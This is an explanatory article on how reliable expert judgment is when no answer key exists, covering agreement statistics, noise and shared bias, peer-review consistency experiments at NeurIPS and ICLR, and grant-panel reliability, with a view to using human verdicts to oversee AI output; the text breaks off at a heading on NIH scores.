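# How reliable expert judgment is where ground truth is weak, and whether it can oversee AI

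## What agreement and accuracy mean when there is no answer key

Expert judgment is the assessment of a piece of work by someone trained in its field. Institutions rely on it wherever work can't be checked against a right answer. Journals use it to choose papers, funding bodies to choose research proposals, publishers to choose manuscripts, and investors to choose start-ups. People now also ask experts to judge research plans, essays and designs produced by AI, which can't be checked against a right answer either.

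We can ask whether another expert would have given the same answer (agreement) and whether the answer is right about the quality of the work (accuracy). Statisticians can study agreement from the ratings alone. Accuracy is harder to study because they must compare the ratings with evidence of quality from outside the ratings, and for work of this kind that evidence is either missing or years away.

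Ground truth is an independent fact against which one can check a judgment. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to call a shadow a tumour, but no comparable test shows whether a referee was right to call a paper important. Researchers who want to test the referee therefore pick a criterion, a later outcome that stands in for quality, such as citations for a paper, sales for a novel, or survival for a start-up. The predictive validity of a judgment is the strength of its correlation with the criterion. Weak papers can collect citations and fine novels can sell badly, so a judge who fails to predict sales may still be a good judge of novels.

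An oversight signal is a verdict on AI output that somebody uses to train, select, approve or stop an AI system. It can be one researcher's yes or no to a research plan, or ten thousand ratings that a developer feeds into training.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Only some AI work needs this kind of judgment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task because it has no clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzzy tasks are expensive to grade, so tests of AI progress tend to leave them out. The post *benchmarking real work* makes this criticism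 of HCAST, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, and warns that such tests may overstate what AI systems can do on long projects.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to oversee. Hardly anyone could write down a full rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses easily, and Bowkis and colleagues count this as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. They reserve the label "hard to supervise" for tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up.

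That definition of "hard to supervise" does not include disagreement. The physicists mostly agreed with one another, and they were wrong. So a measure of expert agreement, however good, cannot by itself separate the easy fuzzy tasks from the hard ones, but it can show how much a verdict depends on who gave it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent judges give the same work the same rating. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but it is badly misleading when most of the work gets the same verdict. In an invented example, two judges independently read the same 100 manuscripts, and each accepts 20.

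| | Second judge accepts | Second judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| First judge rejects | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judges agree on 76 of 100 manuscripts, but the second judge accepts only 8 of the 20 that the first accepts. When one judge accepts a paper, the other is therefore more likely to reject it than accept it.

Most of the 76% comes from the large pile of rejections. Two judges who each accepted 20 papers by lottery would, on average, both accept 4 and both reject 64, and would therefore agree on 68 without reading a word. Cohen's kappa is the standard correction for this. With p for the observed proportion of agreement and p_e for the proportion expected by chance, the formula is

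κ = (p − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

and for the table it gives (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. On this scale 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two judges have achieved a quarter of the agreement that was available to them beyond chance.

Agreement here exceeds chance by 8 papers in 100, not by 25%. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) make the mistake of reading kappa as a percentage above chance in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, when they explain their average kappa of 0.17.

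Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, uses an invented observer who answers "no" to everything to show why raw agreement needs to be corrected for chance. This observer agrees 80% of the time with a colleague who says "no" 80 times in 100, but kappa, which makes that correction, is 0.

However, kappa depends on the share of items that are good as well as on the judges' skill, and this matters most in selective settings, where that share is small. Bland uses a simple model in which each judge is equally likely to be right whether an item is good or bad. If that probability is 90% and the judges' mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of items regardless of how many are good. But kappa will be 0.64 if half the items are good and only 0.25 if one in twenty is, even though the judges are equally skilled in both cases. A kappa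 from a journal that accepts half its submissions is therefore not comparable with one from a journal that accepts one in twenty.

The invented table fits the same model. Two judges who are each right 86% of the time, reading a pile in which about 8 papers in 100 are truly good, would on average produce those numbers. Competent judges could therefore have a kappa of 0.25, but the kappa doesn't prove they are competent, because the table would look the same if both were responding, a little unreliably, to the authors' fame.

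### From one judge to several

Many journals and funders collect scores as well as verdicts. The usual measure of agreement for scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the total variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the works. If the judges agree on the score for each work, and different works get different scores, the ICC is 1. If ratings of the same work vary as much as ratings drawn from all the works, it is 0.

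Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate reliability with six made-up patients and the angle through which a joint in the lower back can bend. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the measurement errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43. Koo and Li could split the total this way because they had invented the true angles. Nobody has the true values for manuscripts, so statisticians instead estimate the part of the variance that the judges have in common, which may not reflect quality.

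The ICC comes in ten forms, and a reader needs to know two things about the one reported: whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and whether it describes a single judge's rating or the average over several judges. If one judge marks everything a point lower than a colleague but ranks the works identically, the gap lowers an ICC for absolute agreement but doesn't affect an ICC for consistency. The ICC for an average is always higher than the ICC for a single rating. Koo and Li stress that no standard value marks acceptable reliability, but as a rule of thumb they call anything below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Bornmann and colleagues found an average ICC of 0.34 for a single journal reviewer.

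Averaging helps because errors that point in different directions partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average of k judges is

R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.34, the average of three judges' ratings has a reliability of (3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. Five judges reach 0.72, and six reach 0.76, just above the "good" threshold of 0.75. Passing 0.9 would take eighteen, because each added judge improves reliability less than the one before.

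Data from real raters follow the curve closely. *Better Together* analysed raters who scored intelligence reports against US tradecraft standards. The ICC of their averaged score was 0.50 for two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. Starting from the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for fifteen. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the usual way of computing an averaged ICC already contains the same algebra. Ratings of AI output follow the same pattern. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbots' answers about recovery from spinal surgery. The single-rater ICC for relevance was 0.15, and averaging all three raised it only to 0.35.

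The formula applies only if the extra judges are of the same kind as the existing ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) gives the example of rating children's aggressiveness. If trained students do the rating, a researcher can always train more. If the raters have to be the child's parents, there are no more to add, so it is pointless to calculate how reliable five parents' ratings would be. A funder with a very specialised proposal is closer to the parents' case, because once the four people who understand the topic have read it, a fifth reader is a different kind of judge.

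Ellis also disputes requiring the same level of reliability whatever the ratings are for. Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a large true difference between the averages of two groups. With a perfectly reliable measure, 42 subjects give an 80% chance of finding it. With a reliability of just 0.10, the same chance requires 388 subjects, which is many more but still feasible. The same reasoning applies to oversight signals. A developer who wants to know which of two AI systems writes better essays can collect verdicts on hundreds of essays and average out the random error. A manager deciding whether to approve one research plan can't average across plans, so the reliability of that single verdict matters.

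### The ceiling on validity

Unreliable judgments cannot predict anything very well, and the limit is exact. The attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, relates the correlation one observes to the correlation one would see if both measures were free of random error:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_judgment × R_criterion)

Here the two R terms are the reliabilities of the judgment and of the criterion. Neither these reliabilities nor r_true can exceed 1, so the observed correlation with any criterion is at most the square root of the judgment's reliability. For one judge with an ICC of 0.34, that limit is √0.34, or about 0.58.

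| Judges averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with a criterion | How often the higher-rated of two works is the better one, at that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 84% |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 88% |

The last column converts the correlation into the chance of correctly ranking two works drawn at random, where guessing would give 50%. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve and treats the criterion as if it were quality itself.

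These are best cases because they assume a criterion without random error and judges whose common opinion tracks it perfectly. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.6, the highest correlation a single judge can reach falls to 0.45. If the judges' common opinion also correlates with the criterion at only 0.5 before random error is taken into account, a researcher would observe a correlation of 0.23. A low observed correlation can come from noisy judges, a noisy criterion, or judges who care about something the criterion leaves out, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

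Researchers often run the formula backwards to estimate how well the judges would have done without random error. The estimate depends a good deal on which reliability they use. In *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.96 with one published reliability and 0.83 with another. Such corrections are useful for theory, but the uncorrected figure is the one that applies when an organisation has to act on one actual verdict.

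The formula assumes that errors in the judgment are unrelated to errors in the criterion. Judgments can exceed the ceiling if this assumption fails, but that is not a good sign. It fails when the verdict itself changes the outcome. For example, if a prestigious journal accepts a mediocre paper by mistake, the paper may gain citations from the journal's name, which would make the decision look correct.

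### Outcomes known only for accepted work

Another difficulty is that most criteria exist only for work that was selected. A start-up without funding may never launch, and a novel that every publisher declined has no sales. A researcher who wants to know whether judges' scores predicted success must usually study only the work that was selected, where the scores are all high and close together.

Statisticians call this range restriction. As *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* recounts, Karl Pearson noticed that a correlation shrinks when the sample covers only part of a variable's range. Suppose the fifth of submissions with the highest scores from the single judge in the table are accepted. Among the accepted works, the correlation between score and outcome falls from the ceiling of 0.58 to about 0.32, again assuming bell-shaped scores. The judge hasn't changed, but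 the calculation no longer includes the clearest cases, which are the hopeless submissions that the judge correctly marked as hopeless.

Harsher selection makes the distortion worse. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, an analysis of how UK medical schools choose students, explains how low reliability and a low ratio of places to applicants each widen the gap between the correlation observed among entrants and the correlation across all applicants. Formulas can correct for the restriction, but they require the spread of scores among all applicants, and they assume that score and outcome are related in the same way for the rejected as for the accepted. Usually nobody has observed that relation for rejected work. A weak correlation among accepted work is therefore poor evidence that judges cannot tell good from bad, since they may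 be able to reject the bottom half even if they cannot rank the top tenth.

The same mechanism lowers reliability scores, which can make agreement look like disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) compared four Norwegian research funders that all use a scale from 1 to 7. At one of them, the Foundation Dam, reviewers differed from an application's average score by just 0.54 points, the smallest gap of the four, yet the single-reviewer ICC was also the lowest, at 0.18. This happened because the applications' scores were so close together that even small differences between reviewers outweighed the differences between applications. The same is likely when experts compare several strong AI systems, because if the outputs are all about equally good, the ICC will be low however careful the experts are.

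### Noise and shared bias

Disagreement has more than one source. In a 2021 book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, and divide it into three kinds. Level noise is the tendency of some judges to score everything higher or lower than their colleagues, as when one court judge gives long sentences and another gives short ones. Pattern noise arises when judges react differently to particular kinds of cases. For example, one reviewer may be hard on quantitative proposals and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the variation within one judge from one day to the next.

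Occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, can be large. When software developers estimated the completion time for the same task on two separate days, their two estimates differed by 71% on average, according to *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book.

The three kinds of noise need different remedies. An editor who knows that one referee is always severe can rescale that referee's scores, but this removes only level noise. Asking the same referee again a month later and averaging the two scores would reduce some occasion noise. It would not reduce pattern noise, because the referee would bring the same sympathies to the second reading. Only averaging in other referees' scores can do that. For the same reason, a judge's agreement with their own earlier ratings is weak evidence of how well other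 judges would agree with them.

None of these remedies corrects an error that all the judges share. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives the example of several people estimating how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. Their estimates differ, and that spread is noise. They are also all too optimistic, and the average shortfall is bias. If the job takes twelve weeks and the estimates centre on eight, a thousand more estimates will make the average more precise, but it will still be about eight.

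When a true value exists, the average squared error of a single judgment is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Averaging k independent judges divides only the squared noise by k. Suppose judges on a ten-point scale share a bias of 1 point and have a noise of 2 points. The average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 for one judge, 1 + 4/4 = 2 for the mean of four judges, and 1 + 4/100 = 1.04 for the mean of a hundred. Adding more judges can't bring it below 1, the square of the shared bias.

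In fuzzy work, where nobody knows the true value, we can measure how much judgments scatter but not how far their average is from the truth. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind. You can see how widely the holes are scattered but not where the bull's-eye was, so a tight cluster on the centre looks the same as a tight cluster well off it.

Kappa and the ICC measure how closely judges agree, without reference to the right answer. Low reliability guarantees low validity, but high reliability only makes high validity possible. If every member of a panel, knowingly or not, scores research plans by how fluently they are written, the ratings will differ from plan to plan and match from judge to judge, and the ICC will be close to 1. The calculation counts the judges' shared preference for fluent prose as "true" variance because they all have it. The Spearman-Brown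 formula will correctly predict that a larger panel would be even more reliable, but that would not make its ratings more valid. Training an AI system on this panel's verdicts would reward it for writing fluently.

Agreement is even less informative when the judges have talked first. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that scores can converge after a discussion because judges defer to authority or anchor on whoever spoke first, without learning anything more about the proposal. If a panel reports only a consensus score, an outsider cannot tell whether its members agreed before the discussion. Reliability has to be estimated from ratings that the judges gave separately, and evidence about shared bias has to come from outside the group: a later outcome, a case with a known answer, or an expert who does not share the judges' training.

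## How consistent peer review of papers is

In peer review, researchers in a paper's field advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. Studies of how well these reviewers agree go back to the 1960s, and one machine learning conference has also put the same papers through the whole process twice. Computer science conferences review full papers and are often the final place of publication. Most of the recent evidence comes from two of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

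### Assignment and first reviews

A NeurIPS submission goes to an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, and to at least three reviewers. Chance affects the result before anyone reads the paper, because another set of reviewers would have different expertise and tastes. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the organisers say growth has made these assignments noisier, because they had to recruit more first-time area chairs and because new topics have grown faster than the supply of people qualified to judge them. To guard against collusion, they also gave less weight to reviewers' own bids for papers and more to automatic matching, which they think added further noise.

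Each reviewer then reads the paper and gives it an overall score. This score combines soundness, clarity, originality and significance, so two reviewers who agree on all four can still give different overall scores if they weigh them differently. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that overall ratings at ICLR correlate most strongly with scores for contribution, followed by scores for soundness, so the vaguer criterion seems to matter more.

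Bornmann and colleagues pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers. These averages are probably too high, because larger studies found less agreement. In the fitted model, the ICC falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect publication bias, since small studies are easier to publish when they find high agreement. Giving large studies more weight lowers the average ICC to 0.23, but this method assumes that all the studies measure the same underlying value, which they clearly don't.

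Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed with each other no better than reviewers in the social sciences did. Hiding the authors' names made no detectable difference to agreement, but only 3 of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from journals known to hide them.

Some of the disagreement arises because editors deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. An editor who picks one specialist and one generalist will get a lower ICC than one who picks two specialists, but may learn more about the paper. Bornmann and colleagues cite one researcher who regards too much agreement as a sign that the editor chose redundant reviewers.

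### Discussion and decision

Next the authors reply to the reviews, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. Agreement rises sharply at this stage. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) compared scores before and after discussion at ICLR 2025. The correlation between two reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers raised 30% of the scores and lowered 1.5%, and most of those who raised a score had started below their colleagues.

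This could mean that the authors had persuaded the doubters. Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much agreement could appear without persuasion by simulating similar score changes with no new information about the papers. The correlation still rose to 0.26, an increase more than half as large as the real one, and the selection of papers got slightly worse. Real rebuttals do correct misreadings, so the simulation can't show that discussion harms selection. But the organisers of NeurIPS 2025 noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the exchange with authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

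A better test is whether discussion brings two separate committees closer together. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers, from 0.575 to 0.586.

The area chair then recommends a decision, and senior colleagues check it against others. At a journal, an editor decides. Area chairs use their own judgment as well as the reviewers' scores. In 2025 some won acceptance for papers that the reviewers disliked, and others found serious flaws in highly rated papers. These judgments would also vary if the same papers were reviewed again. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) simulated second committees from ICLR's public scores. With a fixed rule for turning scores into decisions, two committees of four reviewers disagreed on 21.9% of papers. Adding random variation at the decision stage raised this to 25.7%.

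### The same papers before two committees

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran an experiment on peer review when they chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two separate committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees randomly, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same fields. Authors knew about the experiment and wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

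| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1%, and split on 43. Two lotteries with the same acceptance rates would agree on 61.3%, so

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

That is about twice the average kappa for single journal reviewers, as one would hope from committees that pool several opinions. Even so, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and about 63% of the papers that the first accepted.

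NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a design close to the first, except that the organisers randomly split the reviewers separately for each paper instead of dividing the whole pool once. Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99 and they disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have disagreed on 35.1%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. Kappa for these decisions is about 0.34.

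Consistency probably stayed about the same between 2014 and 2021, while the conference grew fivefold. Measured disagreement fell from 25.9% to 23.0%, but the 882 papers in the 2021 figure include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreement automatically. Huang calculates that without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and kappa falls to 0.31.

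### Why selective venues are more arbitrary

The 2021 data suggest that a conference would be less reliable if it were stricter and accepted only the papers it considered outstanding. Of the papers in the experiment, one committee chose 29 for talks or "spotlights", the conference's top categories, and the other chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists.

A paper can meet a high acceptance standard by being excellent, or by being good and drawing enthusiastic reviewers. Good papers far outnumber excellent ones, so as the standard rises, good papers that got lucky make up more of those accepted, and their luck doesn't carry over to a second committee. The table shows the size of this effect when scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.58 between committees, which is about the correlation for 2021.

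| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that a second committee would keep | Accepted papers that a lottery would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 25% | 53% | 25% |
| 3% | 25% | 3% |

The committees are equally skilled in every row of the table. The actual overlap for talks and spotlights was only about 11%, perhaps because the organisers also chose these papers for their broad appeal, which is harder to agree on. Loosening the standard for acceptance improves consistency less than the table might suggest. When Beygelzimer and colleagues also counted the rejected papers that area chairs had marked as possible accepts, the share of accepted papers that would change fell to 42.7%. Choosing papers at random would also produce most of that drop, and the improvement over chance stayed at 35%.

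### How much is opinion, and do the scores predict citations?

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: one shared by all the paper's reviewers (variance 1.28), one for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency (0.24), and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper (1.27). With harshness removed, about half of the variation in a reviewer's score was subjective, meaning that the paper's other reviewers did not share it.

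The subjective share is probably higher than half. Cortes and Lawrence find their 50% consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, but that correlation is between averages of at least three scores. If single reviewers had a reliability of 0.5, averages of three should correlate at 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, and so a subjective share of about 70%. The gap may arise because reviewers on the same committee influence one another. The model's estimate of shared quality would then include agreement that another committee would not reproduce.

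Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the submitted papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other good venues. The correlation among those 680 was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

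The correlation between scores and citations is 0.22 among the rejected three-quarters of papers and 0.05 among the accepted quarter, but part of this gap is expected because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. If scores and citations were related in the same way for all papers, the correlation among accepted papers would be about 0.15. The observed 0.05 is only about two standard errors lower. The relationship among accepted papers is also weak in larger samples. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 for 4,920 ICLR papers and between 0.09 and 0.10 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. Reviewers' scores therefore help very little in predicting which accepted papers will be cited.

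Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations among the papers accepted in 2014, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence guess that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later makes a paper easier to cite.

Citations are only one way to judge a paper. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared accepted and rejected ICLR papers by disruptiveness, which is roughly how far a paper turns later work away from earlier work. The two groups had almost identical averages, and the rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the most disruptive tenth.

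### Authors as judges of their own papers

Conference decisions often conflict with how authors rank their own papers, even though authors should be best placed to compare them. During NeurIPS 2021, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

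When co-authors ranked the same two of their joint papers, they disagreed with each other 32% of the time, so reviewers may not be the only cause of the inconsistency. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that a paper has a single true quality, but co-authors may also favour the paper they worked on most. The authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance. Their median estimate for a paper was 70%, and the conference accepted about 26%. Only about a third of the requested rankings came back, so the authors who answered may not be typical.

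Authors' rankings of their own papers help predict later citations. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) collected these rankings at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and counted citations over the following 16 months. Papers that authors ranked first received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked last. Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do.

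For rejected papers, there is good evidence that authors' own rankings predict citations better than review scores do. Authors' favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their least favourites 6.4, while sorting the same authors' papers by final review score gives 10.0 and 9.2. For accepted papers, the advantage of authors' rankings depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the same authors' other submissions. At the 75th percentile, which a single paper barely affects, both methods give 21 citations for the high group and 15 for the low group. Authors may also promote their favourites more, in which case the ranking would be partly a cause of the citations. ICML nevertheless adopted a self-ranking policy for 2026. Su and Su describe noisy review scores as background to the policy in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking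 in reviews*.

### Borderline papers and missed errors

Defenders of peer review reply that most of the disagreement concerns papers that could reasonably go either way, and evidence from 2021 partly supports them. That year, area chairs could mark a decision as one they wouldn't mind seeing moved up or down. Counting those near-misses as agreement lowers the share of papers on which the committees disagreed from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the chairs considered the paper borderline and saw no real dispute. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. However, the answers covered fewer than half of the disputed papers, and in 24 cases the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

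The reply also doesn't show that the list of accepted papers is reliable. If many papers sit near the threshold, many acceptances depend on which reviewers are assigned, even when each decision is reasonable.

Another defence of peer review is that it catches errors, which scores measure badly. Some of the 2021 disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close prior work that the other had missed. Suppose one of three reviewers spots a broken proof. The ICC will be low and the average score may be high, but that reviewer is right and a good area chair will reject the paper. Such disagreement is useful, and averaging the scores would hide it. But when only one committee finds an error, the other would have let it through.

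Reviewers also sometimes find flaws that may not be there. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted published articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognised the articles. Of the nine that went through review again, eight were rejected, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The invented institutions may have lowered the articles' prestige, so the second reviews are not strictly comparable with the first.

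Review may also improve papers. In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues used language models to analyse the review correspondence of 8,000 *Nature Communications* papers. Papers that drew stronger criticism and needed more revision were later cited more. The criticism may have made those papers better, or reviewers may have pressed harder on papers with more important claims.

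### What has changed since 2021

The two NeurIPS experiments remain the only direct measurements at large machine learning conferences, and newer estimates rely on simulation. Huang used final ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement, since its estimate with four reviewers was also lower than the disagreement measured at NeurIPS in 2021.

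First-round scores show a clear decline. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to ICLR's scores for each year and simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers. They define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' scores have in common.

| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Modelled correlation between two reviewers | Accepted papers that a rerun would keep | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
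| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

Between 2023 and 2025, the scores for a given paper did not become more scattered, so careless reviewing by an overloaded community is an unlikely explanation for the lower consistency. The scores of different papers moved closer together. Clear accepts became rarer, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal grades, just above or just below the threshold. Range restriction also lowered the ICC at one of the Norwegian funders. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether outstanding papers had become a smaller share of submissions or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

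Most of the deterioration in 2027 happened because ICLR cut its rating scale from six levels to four and papers had about three reviews each instead of about four. In the simulation, a fifth of all papers tied at the cut-off. Restoring the fourth review would take about fifty working years of reviewers' time and reverse less than half of that year's deterioration.

Reviewers have also started to use AI. After ICLR 2026 received more than 75,000 reviews, its organisers ran two detectors over them and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-written (ICLR, 2026). If many reviewers rely on the same few models, their scores could agree more because they share the models' errors. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with one of two forms of AI assistance, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how each was produced.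 This can show whether assisted reviews look better to area chairs, but measuring whether decisions have become more consistent would require a second committee.

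## How grant panels score proposals and what the scores predict

Grant reviewers have a harder job than journal referees because they judge research that nobody has done yet. A funder usually sends each proposal to a few reviewers, who separately score the idea, its likely impact and the team's ability to carry it out. Many funders then convene a panel, which discusses the better-scored proposals and recommends some for funding.

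### How far reviewers agree

Hesselberg and colleagues obtained 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They dropped incomplete records and proposals with only one comparable review, which left 89,284 reviews. The earlier *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) covers 23,414 ratings that the Austrian Science Fund collected between 1999 and 2009. The last column of the table uses the Spearman-Brown formula.

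| Funder | Reviews per proposal | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average of all reviews | Reviewers needed for an ICC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 2.8 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 9 |

The Norwegian ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65 are for the average of three to five scores. The ICC for a single reviewer's score is only 0.18 to 0.29. If a funder whose averages had an ICC of 0.50 replaced all its reviewers, the new averages would correlate with the old ones at only 0.50. If it accepted the top quarter of proposals, just under half of its original choices would be accepted again.

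Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score lay from the average for its proposal to see where the disagreement came from. The typical distance was 0.57 points on the seven-point scale. Stable differences between reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in this distance. Another 24.1% came from differences between proposals, since some divide reviewers more than others. The largest part, 55.2%, was residual, meaning it was specific to one reviewer's reading of one proposal. Most of the rest came from the Kavli Trust, which has only twelve reviewers.

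These are shares of the variation in disagreement, not in the scores themselves, so the 3.1% for reviewers doesn't by itself show that harshness and leniency matter little. If half the reviewers always scored a point too high and the other half a point too low, they would all be equally far from the average over many proposals. The reviewer share would then be zero, even though harshness and leniency caused all the disagreement. A more convincing test is to rescale each reviewer's scores to remove habitual harshness or leniency. When Hesselberg and colleagues did this, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%, so correcting for harsh reviewers would do little for these funders.

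The two studies mostly agree about the humanities, although they use different measures. In Norway, disagreement was greatest in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences. Humanities reviewers also disagreed more than natural science reviewers in Austria, where scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of about 12.5 points out of 100 in the humanities and 11.6 in the natural sciences, calculated from the variances that Mutz and colleagues report. Even so, the humanities had the highest single-reviewer ICC in Austria, 0.32, and the biosciences had the lowest, 0.18. The ICC was higher in the humanities than in the natural sciences because the proposals' average scores were much further apart.

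Reviewers agree more about what not to fund than about what to fund. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, credit this finding to a 1981 study by Cole and Simon. This makes sense, because reviewers can identify a flaw such as a missing control group but can only guess whether a project will lead to a breakthrough. However, when most proposals are rejected, some of the agreement on rejections is due to chance. We need data on later outcomes to tell whether reviewers judge weak proposals more accurately than strong ones.

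### The dispute over NIH scores

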